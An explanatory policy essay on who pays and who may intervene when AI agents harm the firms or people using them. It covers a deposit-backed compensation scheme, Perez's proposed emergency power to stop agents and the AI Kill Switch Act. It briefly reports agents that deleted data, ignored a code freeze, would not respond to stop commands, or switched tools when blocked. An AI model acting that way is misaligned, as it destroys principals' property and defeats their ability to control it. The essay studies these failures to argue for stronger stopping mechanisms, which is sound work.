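The Lobstar Wilde incident shows a problem that better records would not solve. The scheme assumes that one party runs the agent and another suffers the loss, but Pash built and ran his own agent, so he would have been paying himself. The same is true of any firm that builds its agents in-house. The scheme would suit Replit's customers much better, because they use an agent that another company runs.

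The payout is also fixed in advance and may have little to do with the size of the loss. Providers do not have to join, and the researchers have not worked out what a promise should cost or how large a deposit should be. A dishonest provider could trigger breaches in its own sessions and drain the deposit before real users filed claims. The proposal is closer to a performance bond than to ordinary insurance, in which premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few.

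### A legal power to stop agents

Compensation comes after the damage, and Perez argues that the law should also say who may stop a running AI system, on what evidence, and when it may start again. He surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement about stopping. Even the stop button in the EU's rules is for the people using the system, and no public authority can order them to press it.

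Governments therefore improvise, as the US did on 12 June 2026 when it used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez wants a dedicated emergency power instead. When serious harm is imminent, a public agency could order companies to interrupt a specific activity. These orders could go to companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, which would expire after a short time and be open to quick review.

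For evidence, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and he kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases the system could have been stopped but wasn't, and in 506 of these legal authority was missing.

The strongest objection to a public power to stop agents comes from the same data. Most of the cases with missing authority involved harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, while agentic systems usually lacked a technical means of stopping them. The incidents in which agents harmed their principals fit this pattern. The Meta director had the right to stop her own agent, but the commands she sent from her phone did not work. Knight's staff did not need a regulator's permission to disconnect the router. A public power would also be too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, and stopping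 an agent does not undo a completed payment.

Perez accepts both points. He notes that an agent blocked from one tool may try another, and that commands the model has already issued can keep running after it is shut off. He therefore also proposes requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point they control. He suggests that the law could also require a delay for certain irreversible actions, so that a transfer waits before it settles and a deletion stays recoverable. These two proposals would help principals more than the emergency power would, and they resemble the measures that would have helped PocketOS.

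A narrower bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large AI developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors are worried about catastrophic harm, and the bill would not give a small firm a way to stop a purchasing agent.

### Principals left to protect themselves

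There is a reasonable case for making principals bear their own losses. A firm chooses whether to deploy an agent and can usually set a spending limit more easily than anyone else, whereas customers and other investors have no say in the deployment. If someone else always paid for the losses, the firm would have less reason to set a limit. This also explains why regulators concentrate on protecting outsiders. Trading rules protect a broker's own money partly because the broker's failure would hurt others, a concern that doesn't arise when a shop's agent orders too many sensors.

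The argument is weaker when the principal does not control the relevant safeguard. Lemkin could not enforce a code freeze on Replit, and Crane could not add a delay to Railway's older interface, so each company was better placed than its customer to prevent the loss. Individual users and small firms can also rarely negotiate an AI provider's terms, and many cannot test an agent before they trust it with a credit card.

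A large company can negotiate a higher liability cap, demand access to logs and hire people to test its controls. Someone who pays $20 a month can mainly limit their possible losses, for example by giving the agent a prepaid card with $100 on it instead of their main account details.
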